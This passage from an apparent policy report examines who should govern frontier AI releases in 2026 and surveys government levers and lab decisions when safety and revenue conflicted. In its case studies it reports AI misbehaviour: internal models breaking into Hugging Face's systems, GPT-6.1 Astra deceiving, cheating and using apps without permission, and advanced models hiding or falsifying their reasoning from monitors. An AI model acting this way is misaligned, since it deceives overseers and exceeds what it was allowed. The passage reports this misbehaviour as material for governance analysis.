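| Its intelligence agency only | The flaw stays open everywhere | The flaw stays open at home too | None get it | Gains a way into foreign computers |

When defenders at home get a head start, an attacker who obtains their repaired software can compare it with the old version and work out where the flaw was. Hospitals abroad that haven't received the repair are then easier to attack than if nobody had found the flaw. The lab could avoid this by including foreign hospitals in the restricted release, though its government might object.

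Citizens' interests can also differ from their government's. A model that can search millions of phone records helps officials find terrorists, but it would also help them find the government's critics. A model that writes persuasive messages for a fraction of a cent each is useful to the sender but often not to the recipients.

### Who can speak for the public

A lab's board can see the test results and act within a day. It can also consider people who have no vote in the lab's home country, which for an American lab means more than 95% of humanity. But the public didn't choose the directors and can't remove them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it, and argues that the public should stop entrusting him with so much power. His argument doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere, since someone who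 means well can still misjudge what strangers would accept.

The best argument for letting an elected government decide on releases is that voters can remove it. But a vote expresses a view on AI only roughly, because people are also voting on issues such as taxes and wars. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take over both houses of Congress in January 2027, after midterm elections in which voters were "unhappy about AI". President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. For the next two years, Congress and the president, both elected, may therefore disagree about what the public wants.

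A lab or a government could also ask people directly. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half of the resulting document overlapped with Anthropic's own rules, so the company did learn something new. But Anthropic chose the question, all the respondents were American, and the company had no duty to adopt the result.

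Consultation seems best for general questions that people can settle in advance, such as how much extra risk they would accept to get a medical model a year sooner. It would be hard to use for the 90-day request, because participants would need to see confidential test results and decide within days. It also can't make a rival wait, which only a government can do.

### What governments can do to a launch date

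Governments have several ways to affect a release, and most of them were designed for something else.

| Lever | Effect if testers ask for 90 more days |
|---|---|
| Disclosure law, such as California's SB 53 | The lab can launch at once if it publishes the required documents |
| EU AI Act | The lab can launch at once, but the European Commission can later restrict or withdraw the model in Europe |
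| Voluntary federal testing | Up to 30 days, if the lab agrees |
| Export controls | The government can cut off foreigners immediately and for as long as it likes |
| Procurement | No fixed delay, but the government can refuse to buy |
| Informal request | Whatever the lab accepts |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, by the time they launch a new frontier model, a report on that model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They don't need official approval to launch. The law affects timing only by requiring this documentation and by making it risky for a lab to launch before completing the tests it promised in its framework, so a lab that promised little can launch sooner.

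The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks. Those that sign the act's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, also send a safety report to the European Commission's AI Office around the time of launch. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, but it doesn't license models before release.

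The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its previous year's turnover. On Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, the maximum would be $138 million. This is a weak deterrent for a company that has grown so much since, because a 90-day delay cost $1.7 billion in the earlier example. If the fine were instead based on a year's revenue at the pace of Anthropic's third quarter of 2026, the maximum would be about $2 billion, which could change the decision.

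A lab can also respond to European rules by releasing a model later in Europe than elsewhere. Europeans would then get the model after other people had found some of its faults, but in the meantime a criminal in another country could use it to attack a European bank.

### Federal rules on early access

As of December 2026, no US federal law requires a lab to show the government a model before releasing it, and no agency has a general power to hold a model back until it passes a safety test.

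The nearest thing to government power over releases is an executive order that Trump signed on June 2. According to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026), he asked labs to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, a sharp change from his earlier position. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that national security agencies would get early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks, but that labs can decline and the agencies can't approve or block a launch.

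Officials finished the detailed framework in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but still hadn't published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Without even an outline, outsiders can't tell what result would worry the government, though there may be good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a lab could train a model to pass tests it knew about. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes ways to strengthen the order and objects to accepting high-stakes AI on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

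The labs also signed an accord at the White House on September 29, agreeing to police themselves. On December 2, VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that no new laws or real enforcement had followed.

In the 90-day case, a lab could use the federal scheme to give its testers 30 days, a third of the time they want. It would launch on day 31, just after its rival, and could truthfully say it had cooperated with the government. If the testers are worried about deception, the agencies might not look for it, because the scheme focuses on cyberattacks.

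### The June 2026 export controls

Ten days after Trump signed an order that gave nobody the power to block a launch, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

Export controls let the Commerce Department restrict what American companies supply to foreigners, including those living in the United States. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models anywhere in the world, including access by its own foreign employees. Anthropic said that day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it had to switch off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Presumably it had no quick way to tell which of its hundreds of millions of users were American.

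Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the danger justified this. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details, and the government seemed to be worried about a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which someone asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the model found only minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. The evidence wasn't public, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the company was playing down a danger or the government was exaggerating one.

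By June 27 the administration had partly lifted the ban and was deciding which companies could use Anthropic's new models. OpenAI had also agreed to let the government screen users of a new model of its own, according to *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026). OpenAI may have had several reasons to agree, but it had just seen a rival suddenly lose its best products, which makes even an officially voluntary request much harder to refuse.

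The Commerce Department removed the controls on June 30 after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Full access had been unavailable for 18 days.

The episode shows that a state can stop a release far faster than a trust or a board committee can. That speed would have been valuable if Fable 5 had been truly dangerous. But nationality is a poor measure of danger. The directive's terms cut off a hospital in Toronto but not a criminal in Texas. In practice both lost access, as did every American who used the models to find and repair flaws. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, calls the directive an escalation and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. A lab that did so could obey the next such order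 by excluding only foreigners. That would be better for Americans, but a company whose mission is to benefit humanity would then be serving only one country.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The Pentagon dispute

In June the government wanted fewer people to use Anthropic's models, but in the Pentagon's dispute with the company, it refused to accept any restrictions on its own use of them. Anthropic wouldn't allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems.

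In August a federal court in California found that one of the two designations of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. Neither ruling cancels the other, because they concern separate designations. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

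The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This complicates release decisions because a lab that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off a dangerous user, but a general might worry that the lab could also switch off the model in the middle of an operation. Keeping this control can therefore make a lab a worse military supplier, even though it makes the lab safer for everyone else.

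The government's best argument is that Congress and the courts set limits on what the military may do, and a company's founders have no democratic mandate to add more. Anthropic can answer that it was only declining to sell something for two purposes, as any business may, and that mass surveillance would harm the citizens the government was acting for. That answer seems fairly strong for surveillance. It is weaker for weapons, because citizens may well want their army to have the best ones. But a model that isn't reliable enough to choose targets endangers soldiers and civilians whatever voters prefer.

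The dispute didn't delay a launch, but it showed other labs that holding to their missions by refusing a government's terms can lead to a public label and months in court. Some will decide that their missions don't require them to refuse.

### The cryptography request

Encryption protects bank transfers, medical records and military orders, so a model that weakens an encryption standard affects everybody at once. On November 30 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to last for decades. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, but that it alarmed cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group.

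A few days later The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarized by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The labs had already told the government about the weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

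The NSA's two jobs, protecting American communications and reading other countries', conflict here. Either would lead it to ask for secrecy, the first to gain time to replace weak codes before anyone else learned of the attack, and the second so that foreigners would go on using those codes. The request is therefore not evidence of which job mattered more, and nothing public suggests that the agency wanted the findings for spying.

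In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, the labs said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks, but they announced no pause. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, also favored careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

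If Goldwasser is right, a pause would protect Americans only until a lab elsewhere found the same attack, and it would leave everyone with less time to prepare. The labs' approach seems to serve humanity better than either full publication or a secret shared with one government, as long as the people who maintain encryption in other countries learn enough to repair it. The government's response also matters because a lab that expects every warning to bring a restriction has a reason to give fewer warnings.

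### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei wants Congress to replace this improvisation with law. His November essay outlines legislation with five parts: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the labs, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and government power over the pace of frontier AI development. According to VandeHei and Allen's summary, the government could block training or releases, and a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

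That wait resembles the testers' 90 days, but it would let the lab sell the new model to the public on the first day, as long as its own researchers didn't use it to build a successor. The testers would have to rely on the power to block releases. The essay is an early outline, not a bill.

Amodei also argues that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can usually go further (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026), and that obeying it shouldn't protect a lab from lawsuits when it fails to take reasonable care. A company might be expected to want the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes both passages and strongly agrees with them, though he thinks Anthropic's idea of good safety practice is still woefully inadequate.

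David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, calls the plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He argues that the same fixed costs would burden small companies far more than large ones. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.03% of its revenue at its current pace, while a startup with sales of $40 million would pay half of its revenue and go out of business.

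Lawmakers could exempt small companies from the heaviest duties, as SB 53 does by reserving those duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A threshold could also spare the many small models that businesses customize for themselves, which Sacks worries about too. But safety advocates have long warned that small models can be dangerous, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Lawmakers will therefore have to accept some of the burden Sacks describes or some risk from small models, which he plays down.

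Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Strict product liability rules take effect in the European Union on December 9. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and he has the better argument, because courts can act only after harm has occurred and no lab could pay for the worst disasters.

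An earlier document makes the charge of capture harder to dismiss. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The labs could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

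That bill would not help the testers in the 90-day case, because it allows a delay only when a disaster is imminent. The testers have seen signs of deception but don't yet know what the model might do, and the extra tests are meant to find out.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and says it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. For example, if the draft's test had already replaced the government's other powers in June, officials would have had to show that a catastrophe was looming before they could impose controls on Fable 5. Anthropic might, with some justification, consider that an improvement.

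Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company's draft bill put older proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wants. Mowshowitz objects that people who circulate a bill are telling Congress what they would accept (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

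Sacks thinks Anthropic wants too much regulation and Hashim thinks it asked for too little, but both could be right that the company was serving itself. A large lab would benefit from rules that cost a fixed amount to follow and almost never stop a launch. The October draft fits that description closely. The November essay fits it less well, because Amodei gives up the override of state laws and asks for a waiting period. If that period applies only to models that advance the frontier, it would mostly slow the leaders and let others catch up. The version Anthropic lobbies for in the new Congress will be better evidence of its motives than either text.

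Like Anthropic, Altman and Hassabis have asked for rules, and both published plans by July. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that the leaders of all three companies wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. A critic would see agreement among the three biggest companies as further evidence of capture. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, more usefully concludes that the government should regulate but shouldn't leave the design of the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI. That would be difficult because the labs employ many of the people who understand the models.

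### Whether a state can represent the public

The case for law is that it binds careless labs as well as careful ones, which no company can do. Amodei himself writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Law is also accountable in ways a company cannot be, because citizens can vote out the people who wrote it and courts can make officials explain how they apply it.

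The case against government power over releases is that states act in their own interest, and the three disputes of 2026 provide some support. The government resisted limits on its own use of AI, sorted users by nationality, and asked for research on codes to go through a codebreaking agency. But officials relied on export controls, purchasing rules and a private request, all of which leave them wide discretion. They did not use a law written for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The disputes are therefore better evidence against official discretion than against regulating releases by law. A statute could require officials to state the danger, show their evidence to a judge and lift the order once the lab had fixed the problem.

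Legislatures are slow, however. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. The June directive took effect within hours, so the part of government with the fewest checks on it can most readily act at the speed AI seems to require. Congress could reduce this problem by giving an agency emergency powers in advance, with a short time limit and a right of appeal.

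Governments can also write laws that serve their own interests. The EU's AI Act, one of the strictest AI laws in the world, restricts companies but exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, which include European governments' own most dangerous uses of AI.

Even a fair national law leaves out most of humanity, and no legislature represents everyone. The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on human control of AI, with Hassabis's support, but countries have yet to agree on one. Until they do, how well a state protects foreigners will depend on the kind of danger. A model that could help someone start a pandemic threatens the citizens of the country that made it as much as anyone else, so their government has a strong reason to stop the release, which would protect foreigners too. But if a model is good at breaking into foreign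 computers, it mostly threatens people who can't vote in the country that made it. Their best protection may be a company that includes them in the "humanity" its mission refers to.

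## What labs did when safety and revenue conflicted

Labs that promise to serve humanity have several times faced decisions in which keeping that promise would cost them money. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that Anthropic had tried to prioritize "caution over speed and prudence over profit". Any lab can make that claim, so its decisions are better evidence. The important details of each decision are who made it, on what evidence, what it cost, which interest prevailed, and whether a charter, board or trust played a documented part.

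### Early decisions, 2019 to 2024

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions over the next nine months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The Charter's part in the decision is documented, since the announcement quoted its passage about publishing less as safety concerns grow. But OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no product to sell, so the delay cost it almost no revenue.

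By 2022 OpenAI had investors and a rival, Anthropic. Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The Atlantic later reported that OpenAI's executives had heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot.

OpenAI's management launched ChatGPT without telling the board, which had full legal control of the company. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said in 2024 that the board learned about the launch on Twitter. In OpenAI's defense, developers could already use similar models through its API, and the staff expected little interest in what they called a research preview. The directors might well have approved the launch if management had asked them.

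The two companies' choices match the case in which one lab waits and the other releases. ChatGPT became the best-known AI product in the world, and Anthropic may have given up its best chance at that position by waiting. But nobody at Anthropic could have known in advance what the company would give up. The trust had no power yet, so the founders made the choice without its oversight.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that testers had about a week to check the model for catastrophic risks, and that the company had planned its launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. In August the company published its full safety report and rated the model's overall risk as medium, so the tests may have been rushed and still reached the right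 answer. If they had found something serious, a fixed launch date would have left little time to act on it. The board created its Safety and Security Committee two weeks after the launch.

### Anthropic restricts its Mythos models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company decided not to put it on general sale. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, and it promised up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic wanted them to be able to repair their systems before attackers had an equally capable model.

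At first this cost Anthropic nearly all the sales it could have made from its best model, but by the autumn it had found a way to recover most of them. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's announcement of November 9, the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. As long as the safeguards hold, Anthropic now gives up only the sales that depend on the dangerous abilities.

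Anthropic's decision to restrict the model is probably the best example of one choice serving the mission, investors and the public. The restriction also helped Anthropic in other ways, because announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is good advertising, and the company was short of computers and might have struggled to serve everyone.

Anthropic also chose who got the head start. Amazon and Google, which own large stakes in the company, were among the first partners. They run much of the world's cloud computing, so any sensible list of partners would include them. A small hospital's software supplier might belong on the list too, but Anthropic would be less likely to notice it. The public record doesn't show that the trust or the board took part in the decision.

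### OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, about six weeks after it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also paused some training and tests when Astra approached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On August 18, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was moving resources to safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, OpenAI promised more secure research environments, wider monitoring of models' reasoning and more alignment research.

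The slowdown was short. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 and announced Astra's Critical rating on September 1. The launch began two days later. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, puts the pause over Astra at about a month before release.

According to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), OpenAI limited the released version to defensive security work and planned to open the stronger functions in stages through Daybreak, a program for defenders. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) adds that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get the model over the following week, and that the model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

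OpenAI stood to make a lot of money by launching Astra. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI said Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, which might no longer have been true a month later. But by September 11 so many people were using Astra that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). If OpenAI was already turning away some of its best-paying customers, a few more weeks of tests may have cost it less than the demand suggests.

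Altman or his designate had the final say, but the foundation's Safety and Security Committee conducted a review before the release. This is one of the few cases where a body responsible for protecting the mission had a formal role. The public knows little about what the committee asked for or whether it changed anything. Paul Christiano, who could have examined the alignment results himself, joined the committee six days after the launch.

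OpenAI compromised between safety and revenue. It held back the most dangerous functions and accepted a short delay, but it launched before writing the Critical-level safeguards into its framework. Not For Private Gain also relays a rumor that Astra uses a technique that makes it cheaper and smarter but harder to monitor. If the rumor is true, OpenAI gained a commercial advantage but weakened monitoring, the safeguard that had failed to run in July.

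Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the labs' temporary changes of pace "a good first step" in an interview with Fortune (2026). He wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable by others, and he wanted labs to use the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI restarted training on August 28 because the new controls were ready or because the company was unwilling to wait longer.

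### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after the launch, OpenAI canceled Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back.

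This is the closest real case to the 90-day request, because the fault was in the model itself and a rival's launch would not have made it less serious. OpenAI went further than a 90-day delay and dropped the release. It launched a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month longer for an improved Astra.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra had a real but limited commercial cost. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help. But GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, so the choice was easier than it would have been for a lab with nothing else new to sell.

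Safety and revenue also conflicted less than usual in this case. A model that lies about its work and uses apps without permission is a bad product, and OpenAI's business customers would have noticed. An ordinary software company might have canceled it too. A model that was excellent for customers and dangerous only to other people would better test whether a lab puts safety ahead of revenue.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day. This makes it less likely that the company shelved the model for publicity, but it also means that a similar decision could easily stay secret if nobody talked to a reporter. Jain explained the decision, but the company has not said publicly what part, if any, the safety committee played in it. The two delays that Kolter described in court came months earlier.

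### Anthropic's delays in November

On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei described several delays in one essay. News reports often treated them as one, but the company gave up something different with each delay.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had postponed some launches and would not make new frontier models generally available until it had better misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests. Tests had shown that the existing classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

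In the second delay, Anthropic pushed back pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) of its next frontier Claude model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights from theft. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that existing products stayed on sale. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

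The release pause is stronger evidence of sacrifice than the training delay, because Anthropic gave up sales of models it had already built. But Amodei didn't say how many launches the pause affected or how long it lasted. Fable 5.2 had gone on sale on November 9, so a pause of a few weeks would have cost Anthropic much less than a pause in a year with no new model.

The AI Futures Project, an outside forecasting group, modeled how the six-week training delay would affect safety (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

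The estimate is low because research continues during the delay. As a rough illustration, suppose the new model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster. Going without it for 42 days would then lose about two and a half days of progress. Researchers would still make the rest of that progress, and their discoveries would go into the delayed model.

| Measure | Median postponement, by the group's estimate |
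|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; of nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes for a law | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; of nearly all white-collar work: about 3.5 to 5 months |

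Anthropic's less publicized promise to try the 14-day wait could therefore slow AI far more than the six-week delay if the company kept to the wait, which is an experiment for now.

The estimate measures how much later danger arrives, but Anthropic gave other reasons for the delay. If it uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the public could gain a lot even though capabilities arrive only three days later. According to Nolan, Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from model-building teams to alignment and security, after moving dozens earlier in the year. The latest group is about 2% of its staff but a much larger share of the people who build its models. If they stay in their new jobs, the move will set Anthropic back more than the six-week delay.

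Some readers doubted that there was a delay. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that, after such a public statement, an employee would expose a fake pause. That reply is reasonable, but an employee could expose only a clear lie, and a pause that happened to suit the schedule wouldn't be one.

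Anthropic had other reasons to look careful that month. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices on the day of the listing. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The delay also protected the model weights, the company's most valuable property, whose theft would harm investors as well as endanger the public. These reasons don't show that Amodei was insincere, but the delay may have served both the company's mission and its shareholders.

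Lotz quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay does seem to have a substantial commercial cost, even if it has little effect on danger. Neither Nolan nor Lotz mentions a vote by the board or the trust. The chief executive announced the delay, and Anthropic's policy would have allowed him and the Responsible Scaling Officer to decide on it by themselves.

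In the same essay, Amodei claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz answers that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced into a decision by circumstances. The cases here fit Mowshowitz's description fairly well.

### Models that employees think nobody should release

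Six days before Amodei's essay, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. It drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers who understood what a release would mean told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

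The sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But employees of both companies owned a lot of stock, so they had a financial reason to keep quiet. The report shows that many people close to the test results expected an executive to overrule someone about a release, but it doesn't show that this had happened.

Those results are also becoming less reliable. Researchers have long checked models partly by reading the reasoning the models write before they act. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version. If so, a committee could ask for the right evidence, get an honest report from the testers and still approve a dangerous model.

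One proposal inside the labs is to keep the strongest models for internal use. A lab could still make money from these models by selling what they produce, such as scientific results, or by using them to build the next model. People outside the lab would face less misuse but would depend more on what the company chose to share. Internal models can still cause harm, as they did when a lab's internal models attacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company may hold back even when that costs it money. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

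### Labs without a mission guardian

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or the OpenAI Foundation. If such bodies make labs more cautious, these three labs would probably release models sooner or tell the public less than Anthropic and OpenAI do.

After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure with an independent board. They argued that no single corporation should control such powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to this. Google's management has decided on DeepMind's releases since then.

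Google was nevertheless the most cautious of the large labs in the years that followed. It announced LaMDA, a chatbot model, in May 2021. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives refused requests from Google's researchers to release it, saying it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Google didn't offer the public a rival to ChatGPT until 2023, after ChatGPT had succeeded. Google was an ordinary company with no body charged with guarding a mission, yet it waited well over a year, and OpenAI, which had a nonprofit board, released its chatbot first.

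Google's caution was partly commercial, because a chatbot could damage its reputation by making things up and could also compete with its search advertising. Once a rival had launched, Google lost most of its reason to wait. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before it published a safety report. This suggests that an established business can hold back a model to protect its existing profits, rather than the public, for as long as those profits are at risk.

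Meta has often published its models' weights, the one kind of release that a company can't reverse. Whether that put revenue ahead of safety is debatable, since Meta gave the models away and many researchers wanted them. In November 2022, Meta put a science model called Galactica online, then removed the public demonstration within three days after scientists showed that it produced convincing nonsense. Bad publicity was enough to make Meta do this without an order from any oversight body.

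xAI offers something closer to an experiment, because it changed its legal form. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI was an ordinary company when it incorporated in Nevada in March 2023, became a benefit corporation the next month, and dropped the status in May 2024. It went on describing itself in court as a benefit corporation for at least a year, including in its suit against OpenAI. Nevada requires benefit corporations to report on the public good they do, so the change removed a duty as well as a label.

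xAI's releases show no clear difference before and after it gave up its status as a public benefit corporation. It published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, while it still had that status. In July 2025, as an ordinary company, it launched Grok 4 without a safety report, then published one the following month. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized it for launching without one. Elon Musk controlled the company throughout, which probably mattered more than its legal form.

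xAI looks worse on safety reporting than the labs with guardians, while Google publishes its reports late. But having guardians hasn't guaranteed good reporting. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Not For Private Gain adds that some critics have accused OpenAI of breaking California's safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

The Future of Life Institute's safety index ranks Anthropic and OpenAI above Google DeepMind, which is third. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation may not deserve the credit, because the index counts governance structure as part of a company's grade. A lab with a trust or a foundation therefore has an advantage regardless of what it releases. Both labs also attracted people who worried about AI from the beginning. The same people designed the governance structures and wrote the labs' reports, so their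 concern may explain both.

Nothing here shows that labs without a guardian release models sooner. Google, which has none, waited longer in 2022, and OpenAI, which has one, has had some of the fastest launches in the industry.

### What the cases have in common

| Decision | Who decided | Evidence | Cost to the lab | What prevailed | Documented part of a charter, board or trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
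| GPT-2 in stages, 2019 | OpenAI | Fear of fake text | Very little | Caution | OpenAI cited its Charter |
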